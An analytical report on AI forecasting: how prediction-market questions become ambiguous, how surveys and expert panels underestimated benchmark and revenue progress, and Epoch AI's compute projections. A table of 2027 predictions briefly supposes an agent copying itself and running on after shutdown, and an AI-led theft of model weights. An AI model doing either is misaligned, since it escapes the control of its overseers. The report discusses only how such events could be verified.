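In 2025, Manifold had a market called *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score >=50% in 2025?*. Its description tied the answer to the Top Score Prize, which only open-source contest entries using about $50 of computing could win. A trader asked whether the title and the description matched, since ARC Prize might report much higher scores for expensive models. According to ARC Prize, the best score by any model at the end of the year was 54%, but the contest winner scored only 24.03%, so the answer was No under the description even though the title alone suggested Yes.

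A related market, Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025*, was about the prize-winning score itself. At one point traders expected 41.5% and gave a 23% chance to the 20–30% range, where the winning score fell. The price doesn't show whether some traders were thinking of commercial models or expected better contest entries. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2025) avoided this ambiguity by referring to the prize winner in its title and naming the leaderboard column that would decide the answer.

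Rules can also go out of date. Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024) opened in October 2024, before ARC-AGI-2 existed, and its title doesn't specify a version of the ARC benchmark. In December 2024, an expensive run of OpenAI's o3 scored about 88% on the first version, but the question was still open in November 2025, with a median of June 2026 from 19 forecasters. In a similar market on Manifold, a trader concluded that o3 had passed 85% but had far exceeded the market's cost limit.

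Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* was due to close at the start of 2027 and stood at 46% in February 2026. Its main rule required a contest entry to score at least 85% on ARC-AGI-2 or an official successor. Under a separate clause, the first binding commitment to pay the Grand Prize would be enough if ARC Prize changed the test or the threshold, but this created a new ambiguity.

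ARC Prize then changed the terms. Under the March version of its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the Grand Prize would go to the year's top score, however low, because this was the benchmark's last contest. Reaching 85% would earn a separate bonus. By June, ARC Prize had changed the terms again, offering a $275,000 Grand Prize for the best written account of a solution, judged on six criteria. Judges could have disagreed about whether the March promise had already made the answer Yes or a score of 85% was still required.

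A June copy of the Manifold page suggests that traders gave the ambiguity little thought. An automated account offered to bet on NO at 40%. Its stated reason was that the best low-cost entry had reached only 24% and the gap to 85% was "enormous". Six months later, four teams had reached 85%. Both readings now point to Yes, so the ambiguity did no harm. If the winning score had been 80%, traders would have had a serious dispute over how to resolve the question.

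### "Weak AGI" as judged by industry experts

The Manifold market on "weak AGI" by the end of 2025 relied on "industry experts" instead of Metaculus's four tests. It stood at 29% in March 2025 and 6% in October.

A trader on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* asked how the question would resolve if a model could probably pass the required Turing test but nobody had run it. The creator replied that it would resolve Yes if the creator thought the system qualified and a majority of industry experts agreed, but admitted that this majority was a vague measure. The creator gave no clear answer when asked whether a system that could not solve Montezuma's Revenge might still qualify if experts called it weak AGI.

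The creator also expected AI to reach weak AGI in time but bet on NO, because the experts would probably not recognise it. Another trader objected that people who sell AI have a reason to exaggerate its abilities, which would make YES more likely. The price reflects guesses about both AI and the experts, and an outsider can't separate them. The creator had also bet play money on a question that they would resolve.

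A precisely worded question can still fail to separate people who expect fast AI progress from those who expect slow progress. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI. Two judges could easily agree that the answer was No, because such a claim would be public. But the answer depended mostly on OpenAI's choice of words, so the two groups had little reason to give different odds.

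### The State of AI Report's predictions for 2027

The State of AI Report, a yearly review from the investment firm Air Street Capital, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. One of the nine in the 2026 edition reads, in full, "AGI 2027." The prediction has no definition of AGI, no test and no judge. The choice of definition makes a large difference. In mid-2026, the crowd forecast on Metaculus was slightly more than 50% that AI meeting the site's definition of "weakly general" would arrive by the end of 2027, and less than 25% for AI meeting its definition of "general".

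The table lists the other eight from State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), with what would settle each.

| Prediction | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Visa or Mastercard adopts a dispute rule on liability for purchases by AI agents | The published rule |
| A US state makes businesses accept cancellations and claims from consumers' AI agents | The text of the law |
| A US regulator or exchange blames an abnormal stock move on retail investors' AI agents | An official finding, which may come after the deadline |
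| US AI labs launch products for defence against cyber threats from frontier AI | An announcement, though "frontier cyberdefense" is a loose term |
| An AI-led cyberattack steals the complete weights of a leading lab's closed model | Disclosure by the lab, and agreement that AI led the attack |
| A deployed agent copies itself elsewhere and keeps running after its original is shut down | Disclosure by whoever finds the copy |
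| An agent halves its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without a new model | A controlled comparison, which someone has to run and publish |
| An autonomous AI team beats human-led research on models with equal time and compute | A fair contest, which someone has to run and publish |

The two rules about shopping and cancellations are the easiest to check, but they are weak measures of how fast AI is improving. The prediction about research is closely related to the main disagreement between forecasts of fast and slow progress, but it is much harder to settle. A company could run such a contest privately and withhold the result, or choose a task that suits its AI. The prediction would be far more useful if it named the task and the measure of success, set a minimum number of runs, and required a published comparison with a named human team.

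The State of AI Report grades its own past predictions, which most commentators don't do. By the 2026 edition, it had graded 69 of them, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if a partial hit counts as half. Neither figure measures calibration, because the predictions don't include probabilities. The report also acknowledges that a team could raise its hit rate by making safer predictions.

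The team also grades its own predictions, and some grades look generous. In 2021 it predicted that an image-recognition model would match the best accuracy of the time, 90.88%, with a tenth as many parameters. It counted this as a hit because a Google model reached 89.53% with about a fifth as many parameters, which missed both conditions. It also counted as a hit a 2023 prediction that a large AI company would acquire a maker of AI chips. A note on the scorecard shows that the wording later became "acquires or builds", although the team promises never to edit a prediction after publication.

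Ambiguity seems to have been a bigger problem recently. Eight of the 59 predictions made from 2018 to 2024 were partial hits, compared with five of the ten made in 2025. One of the five was that AI agents would make a "meaningful scientific discovery" from start to finish. Several groups reported discoveries, but the graders found no broad agreement that they were significant. Another was about how opposition to data centres would affect the November 2026 elections, which had not yet taken place when the report came out.

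### How often questions turn out to be ambiguous

The best measurements of ambiguity come from a different field. Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch built a system of AI agents that writes questions from news articles and company forecasts and filters out the vague ones. It produced 1,499 questions on subjects such as court cases, regulation and the economy, all due to close by the end of 2025. A professional forecaster carefully checked a random 100 of them.

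Three of those 100 questions had to be annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of 3.9% from this, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%, compared with the historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus. The interval includes 8%, so the true rates could be the same. All three questions were annulled because data were missing. A US government shutdown had interrupted one series of figures, and for the other two questions the named source did not publish the required number.

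In the same study, three AI agents separately resolved every question and disagreed on 131 of them, or 8.7%. Two of the agents had identical instructions and still disagreed on 70. Some of the disagreements came from poor research rather than poor wording, so the 8.7% overstates how many questions were ambiguous. Human experts who looked at 149 questions before the results rejected about 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and another 17% as trivial or uninteresting.

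It is especially hard to confirm that an obscure event did not happen. A lack of news reports is good evidence that one country has not attacked another, but poor evidence that nothing was added to a long government list. The theft of a model's weights, or an agent copying itself, could also go unreported. Questions about AI probably have to be annulled more often than those in the study, because many stay open for a year or more while companies change products and benchmarks.

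### Forecasting bots and the record on AI questions

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary short-range questions. In Metaculus's summer 2026 comparison, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistically insignificant difference (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot. The bot team's result also depended on choosing the ten best, because a team of all 274 scored 12 points per question below the professionals.

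In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute reaches a similar conclusion from a separate benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagrees. It argues in *Not So Fast* that AI forecasters rely on market prices and so overreact when markets do. It also reports that language models have not matched superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small.

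Neither result shows that bots can forecast AI itself. Forecasting sites usually publish accuracy for all topics together, not for AI alone. The State of AI Report divides its record by topic. With half credit for partial hits, its predictions from 2018 to 2024 scored 75% on industry, 63% on research, 44% on hardware and 38% on investment. Each group contains only 4 to 16 predictions, so grading one or two differently would change how the topics rank.

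*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of these problems.

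One surprise, where an event given a 5% chance happens, proves little, and some experts Alexander consulted doubt that forecasters have a special problem with AI. A run of misses in one direction is more worrying, but it is weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated misses because questions about AI are not independent.

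## Surveys and expert panels that predicted scores and revenue for 2025 and 2026

Several surveys and panels asked AI researchers, experienced forecasters and members of the public to predict benchmark scores and revenue for 2025 and 2026. In most of them, participants underestimated benchmark progress and revenue. The main exception was a survey from the winter of 2024–25, whose benchmark forecasts were mostly close to the actual scores.

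### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants, roughly half superforecasters and half subject experts, forecast threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes four stages in which participants revised their forecasts while discussing them in teams. Participants could win prizes for well-argued explanations. On long-range questions, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting the answers of other skilled forecasters.

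By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer, and the institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters and AI experts had both underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they gave to results that AI systems later achieved. Superforecasters gave 9.3% and experts 21.4% to the result on MATH, a set of competition problems. The figures were 7.2% and 25% for MMLU, and 20.1% and 43.5% for QuALITY, a test of reading long texts. The biggest surprise was gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, to which superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts 8.6%. The experts' figure is close to the 8% that Paul Christiano gave in February 2022.

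The participants were too optimistic about at least one technology outside AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 (experts) or $4.50 (superforecasters) per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities, so the result is weak evidence about how well people forecast AI benchmarks, where scores change quickly.

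*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected benchmark forecasts between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both gave very low probabilities to scores as high as those that models reached on MATH and other tests.

### Who answered the later surveys

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Binksmith runs AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, and Dean and Lifland work at the AI Futures Project. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later reviewed the results. Most respondents came from AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters had some experience in AI, but four in five of those had five years or less. Half of respondents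 expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, far sooner than most experts expect.

The combined forecast for each question is the median of the respondents' medians. The same organisers ran a second survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and uplift, the factor by which AI tools speed up people's work. Nobody can score it in full until the end of 2026.

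The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in mid-2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports 339 experts, including AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions, which come in monthly waves, and the institute usually reports each group's median. It also repeats some questions. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

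The largest surveys of AI researchers go to people who have published at leading conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports on 2,778 of them who answered in October 2023. More than 1,000 answered another round in December 2024. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains how analysts combined the answers from rounds up to 2023. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and then merge the curves into one. Both steps involve judgement, so the resulting date depends partly on the method.

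### Forecasts and outcomes

The writer Benjamin Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and later checked how its forecasts and others were doing. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, is the source for several of the 2026 outcomes below. The benchmarks in the table are:

- RE-Bench, seven open-ended problems in machine learning. A score of 1 matches a strong human reference solution.
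- SWE-bench Verified, 500 repairs to real software written in Python.
- Cybench, 40 tasks from professional hacking contests.
- OSWorld, everyday tasks on a computer, such as updating a spreadsheet.
- FrontierMath, several hundred very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check.
- LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems.

| Question | Forecasters | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
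|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | AI 2025 survey | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI 2025 survey | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | AI 2025 survey | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | AI 2025 survey | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI 2025 survey | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI 2025 survey | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
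| Americans who name technology as the top national problem, end of 2025 | AI 2025 survey | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd alone | – | 32% | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | LEAP experts | about 7% | 14% | at least 33%, soon after the survey |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
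| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | – | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, December 2024 | – | about 2054 | 2026 |

The AI 2025 respondents were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. Their worst benchmark forecast was for Cybench, a hacking test. Many thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on it because such scores might bring more scrutiny. The survey materials also gave an outdated best score of 35%. A US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, as Binksmith and colleagues later discovered.

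The respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Some argued that companies tuned their models for this test and that scores tend to rise quickly once models start making progress on a benchmark. Epoch AI considers these arguments sound and is puzzled that the score stopped at 81%, since models have collectively solved 87% of the problems.

Several of the outcomes are less precise than their decimals suggest. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks. Anthropic reproduced 39 of the 40 Cybench tasks, and its model solved 32 of those. A major update in July 2025 changed most of the OSWorld tasks, so the forecast and the result are for somewhat different tests. Errors of a few points therefore don't mean much, but the misses on Cybench and revenue are too large to explain this way.

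Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer, which is good calibration, but only 58% did for revenue.

Four more questions concerned the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise in the cybersecurity level and 65% for model autonomy, and both rose. The median was only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but the organisers resolved that question as Yes too. In May 2025 they had expected to leave it unresolved because OpenAI had rewritten its risk framework. According to Epoch AI, many respondents doubted that a model could invent a new kind of threat, but the question also covered help to people with basic training, and GPT-5.2 seemed to provide that. The fourth question, about persuasion,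 has no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

The respondents as a group were about right on benchmarks. Those who expected human-level machines later did slightly better than those who expected them sooner, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Half of the respondents expected human-level machines by 2030, and the AI Futures Project observed that a naive reading of the group's accuracy would put the world on track for that date, but respondents with later dates were just as accurate. The two groups disagree less about next year's scores than about how well a high score predicts performance on real work, so another year of scores will not settle their disagreement.

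### How o3 changed the FrontierMath forecasts

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, three weeks after the survey opened. OpenAI reported that the model scored about 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best score was 2%. The AI Futures Project counted 138 people who forecast before the announcement and 275 who forecast after it.

Respondents who answered before o3 was announced gave a median forecast of roughly 10% for the end of 2025. This was about 30 points below the eventual result, and o3 had already passed it before the year began. Those who answered after the announcement gave a median of roughly 50%, about 10 points too high. The combined forecast of 40% was close to the result only because the survey was open both before and after the announcement.

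The later respondents overshot partly because 24% was a high starting point. That figure came from OpenAI's own tests, but the question was decided by Epoch AI's measurements, in which o3 never scored above 18.7%. Epoch AI's reviewer also overshot, and thought 75% was a reasonable forecast because about three-quarters of the problems are at undergraduate or graduate level. That forecast was less than a year early, since the score had reached 94% by September 2026.

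### LEAP's forecasts for the end of 2026

Todd, who was more optimistic than most LEAP members, forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026. AI had passed that score before 2026 began. The AI 2025 respondents, with less evidence, had predicted 40% for the end of 2025. LEAP's experts were pessimistic about the longer run too, with only 23% expecting AI to saturate the benchmark by the end of 2030.

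The forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro went out of date even faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey wave that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon afterwards, about five years early. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

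A reader's comment on the institute's post gives a reason not to make too much of the jump. The test had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 points. The four best models before GPT-5.2 had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A forecaster who expected 14% was predicting about two correct answers.

For time horizons, LEAP used tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The median forecasts for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos, double the starting figure given to panellists. Todd had forecast 6 hours, which looked about right in October. Superforecasters expected an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2028, two years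 earlier than experts did, although in the 2022 tournament they had generally predicted slower progress than experts.

The same wave included a question about AGI, which the Forecasting Research Institute defined as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost at most five times as much to run as the human work costs. This test is broader than either of Metaculus's AGI questions, though it doesn't involve a robot.

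Panellists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and the year they would expect this if it happened. They did not directly forecast when AGI would arrive. The experts' median probability of agreement was 80%, and their median year was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, with a median year of 2047. For the experts, including the 20% chance of no agreement this century moves the year by which agreement is as likely as not to around 2057. Agreement could also come well after the technology, because it depends on persuading panellists.

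### Unsolved problems in mathematics

The largest miss was in research mathematics. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an important open problem, such as a Millennium Problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that OpenAI published a solution to a Millennium Problem in September 2026, 28 years before that date. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts dozens of open problems that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved within a few months.

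In Tao (2026), *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 25 Fields Medal winners object to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark, but they agree that language models can now solve major problems in many fields.

A forecaster whose median was 2054 and who gave every year the same chance would still have put about 4% on success by September 2026. Other forecasters also expected progress to be slower than it was. LEAP's experts gave only a 60% chance that AI would substantially help with a Millennium Problem by 2040, which is a much easier condition. Todd gave 7% to a solution by the end of 2027, because he expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. FrontierMath contains only problems with known answers, so he could not have learned the size of that gap even from a perfect forecast of its scores.

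### Revenue and how companies count it

Almost everyone underestimated revenue, although the size of the error depends on whether revenue is annualized or totaled over the year. Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which for a fast-growing company is far higher than the year's total. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the AI 2025 survey, explains on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she predicted about $17 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI after misreading the question as being about total revenue. The 2025 total was close to $17 billion, while the annualized figure for December was about $30 billion.

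She doubts that the misreading mattered, because she had multiplied the survey's starting value by a growth factor. That starting value, $4.7 billion, was too low because it relied on an August figure for OpenAI. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied 3.4-fold growth. The same growth from $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, so the old figure explains roughly 40% of the miss. The rest came from 4.8-fold growth in a year, which few respondents expected.

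Companies also differ in how they count sales through partners. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use a model and the provider keeps $20, the AI company might report $100 or $80 in revenue. In September 2026, many outlets put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. Axios reported in October, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, that the $70 billion figure counted partner sales in full, as Anthropic does.

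Todd puts Anthropic's annualized revenue that September at around $65 billion. That brings the two companies' total to either $135 billion or $115 billion, though the lower sum mixes two methods of counting. The superforecasters' prediction of $90 billion for the end of the year was too low either way. But whether the total had passed $125 billion depends on which sum is used, so a good forecasting question about revenue has to specify the month, the companies and how to count partner sales. Todd himself forecast $225 billion for all frontier companies at the end of 2026, which he thinks may be too high.

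### Todd's two explanations

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. For three of his own five formal forecasts, the result fell within the range he had given. His other two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too low.

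He gives two main reasons. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between that trend and the earlier, slower one. The faster trend continued. He also says he gave too little weight to the chance that progress would speed up further.

His other mistake was to think of benchmark gains in points. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score that rises from 2% to 4% in six months doubles again to 8% in the next six, while a forecaster who adds points would expect 6%. Doubling has to stop as a score nears 100%. The mistake matters most when scores are very low, as they were on FrontierMath at the end of 2024, when adding points would have led a forecaster to expect almost no progress.

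Cotra's record supports the first explanation. She had overestimated nearly every benchmark for 2025, and in January 2026 she made forecasts that looked bold. Her median for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, up from just under five. She writes in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that this already looked clearly too low by early March. She also expected about 80% on FrontierMath, 14 points below the score models had reached by September.

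Todd's timing makes the forecasting record look somewhat worse than it is. A best score can only go up, so October results can show that a forecast for December was too low, but only year-end results can show that it was too high. This bias can't explain a gap as wide as 32% to 94%.

### Selected panels, hurried answers and moving benchmarks

Results depend heavily on who answers. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of US adults and 91% of Anthropic employees expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Anthropic's employees see new models first, but they also chose to work there, so the survey can't show how much of the gap comes from knowledge and how much from enthusiasm. The AI 2025 respondents may have had a similar bias, since they expected public concern about technology to rise much more than it did. Some groups were also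 very small. Hadshar shows that the experts' date for advanced AI in the 2022 tournament came from only nine AI specialists, and that just five answered a question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare that AGI exists.

Many answers were also quick, and Todd calls his own LEAP forecasts rushed. In the AI 2025 survey, a few dozen people explained their reasoning, and some forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the highest average that the survey's notes suggested was possible.

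People who answer quickly may be more sensitive to wording, but superforecasters from the carefully organised 2022 tournament also gave inconsistent answers. In a follow-up survey, 26% of them gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, yet 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years, or by 2072.

LEAP also had trouble with wording. Panellists predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, but the Forecasting Research Institute at first presented their answers as the probability of each scenario. These differ because someone certain of moderate progress might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the report after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

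The choice of benchmarks also matters, because organisers look for tests on which models score badly but are improving. Tests that are saturated or on which scores never change make uninteresting questions. A score of 2% can fall by only 2 points but rise by up to 98, so a large unexpected change can only be a rise. Companies also train their models to do well on popular tests. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks give clear feedback and rarely require work on several things at once, unlike real AI research on millions of lines of code. Forecasts of AI's effects on the wider economy have not been too low in the way that forecasts of benchmark scores have. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026, and so far there has been none.

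## Epoch AI's projections of training compute and data centres

Unlike most survey respondents, Epoch AI publishes the assumptions behind its projections, so readers can check each one. Its best-known projections cover training compute and the data centres that supply it. These are easier to extrapolate than capabilities because developers have to order chips and power years ahead.

### The 2024 projection

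Epoch AI estimates the training compute of past models, either from the size of the model and its training text or from the number of chips and the length of the run, and then fits a growth rate to the largest runs. Its *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) puts that rate at about four times a year. Growth at that rate would lead to a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, 10,000 times the estimated 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.

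Epoch AI then asked whether one developer could get enough power, chips and data for such a run, and whether unavoidable delays would make it too slow. The table shows the ranges for 2030. An H100-equivalent is the peak computing power of one H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time.

| Constraint | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
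| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays between and within chips | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The last constraint arises because each training step must wait for the previous one, so beyond some point extra chips no longer shorten a run. Epoch AI expected power to run short first, then chips.

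Its estimate of the power needed starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024:

- Meta used about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other equipment, the chips needed 27 megawatts (MW).
- A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger.
- By 2030, Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per watt. It expected a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double that again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24.
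- Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 200, so the run would need roughly 200 times 27 MW, which Epoch AI rounds to 6 gigawatts (GW).

Epoch AI expected the capacity of US data centres to grow by 15% a year, from 40 GW to about 90 GW. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of this and used 80% of its share for one training run, the run would have 8 GW, slightly more than it needed. The result is sensitive to the growth rate, and Epoch AI considered rates from 10% to 30% achievable. At 10%, total capacity would reach only about 71 GW, leaving 11 GW for AI, of which the run would get 3 GW.

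Epoch AI projected what would be technically feasible. It did not try to predict whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required, so the projection would not be proved wrong if the largest training run in 2030 were smaller.

A year later Epoch AI repeated the projection for Google DeepMind, with a closer look at costs. *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Epoch AI's summary of the results, projects that the clusters used for frontier training would cost over $100 billion by 2030 and could support runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP. That is half its 2024 projection, a difference of only six months if training compute grows fourfold each year. The full report, *AI in 2030*, lists the most credible reasons for the trend to break. Investors could lose confidence, governments could regulate tightly, or chips and energy could run short. AI could also automate much of AI research, which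 might accelerate the trend.

### Dated claims for 2026 and 2027

If training compute for the largest run grows fourfold each year and reaches 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, the largest run would use about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 and 3 × 10²⁷ in 2027. Extrapolating the trend at the time, Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. The first such model in its data was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

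In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* predicted that xAI's Colossus 2 would be the most powerful AI data centre of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents. The leading site in mid-2024 had 100,000. If training runs kept growing on trend, the largest one in late 2027 could use 2.5 million.

According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest single data-centre site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page.

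For the largest run's compute to grow fourfold a year while chip sales grow 2.5-fold, the run has to use a rising share of the world's chips, last longer or use less precise arithmetic. Epoch AI found that runs had been getting 20% longer each year, which would raise growth only from 2.5-fold to threefold. The trend can continue through 2027 if companies put a growing share of their chips into one run, but they can't keep raising that share for long. *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on LessWrong, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029.

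### From one gigawatt to a training run

Suppose a company devotes a one-gigawatt site to a single training run for 100 days.

- Each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, so the site can run 500,000 chips.
- At its peak each chip does 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is typical of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The whole site could do 1.25 × 10²¹.
- Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. If the run uses 35% of the peak, the site does 4.4 × 10²⁰ operations a second.
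- There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so the total is 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or about 4 × 10²⁷.

The same method gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4's training run, close to Epoch AI's estimate. *Slowdown After 2028* puts that run at about 24,000 A100 chips, each with a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and the calculation assumes 35% utilisation for 100 days. The gigawatt run is about 190 times as large as GPT-4's.

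OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. Outsiders estimate that models trained on the largest clusters of 2024 used about 8 to 15 times as much compute as GPT-4, or 1.6 to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If GPT-4.5 falls in that range, the gigawatt run is 13 to 24 times larger.

Different inputs can halve the result. A gigawatt of H100s, at 1,700 watts and 10¹⁵ operations a second each, would perform only 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time. Companies also need chips for other work, and Epoch AI estimates that training, experiments and inference (running finished models for users) have each taken about a third of AI's power. With a third of the site, the run in the original example would come to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is still at least four times the compute used to train GPT-4.5 and more than the trend requires for 2026.

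### Gigawatt sites running in late 2026

Epoch AI follows construction through satellite images and permits, as Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page explains. By its estimate, only one site that it tracks had passed a gigawatt of computing equipment by November 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives these figures for 6 November:

| Site | Power for computing equipment | Estimated total with cooling |
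|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Anthropic and Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 1,240 MW |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 946 MW | 1,140 MW |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | 824 MW | 990 MW |

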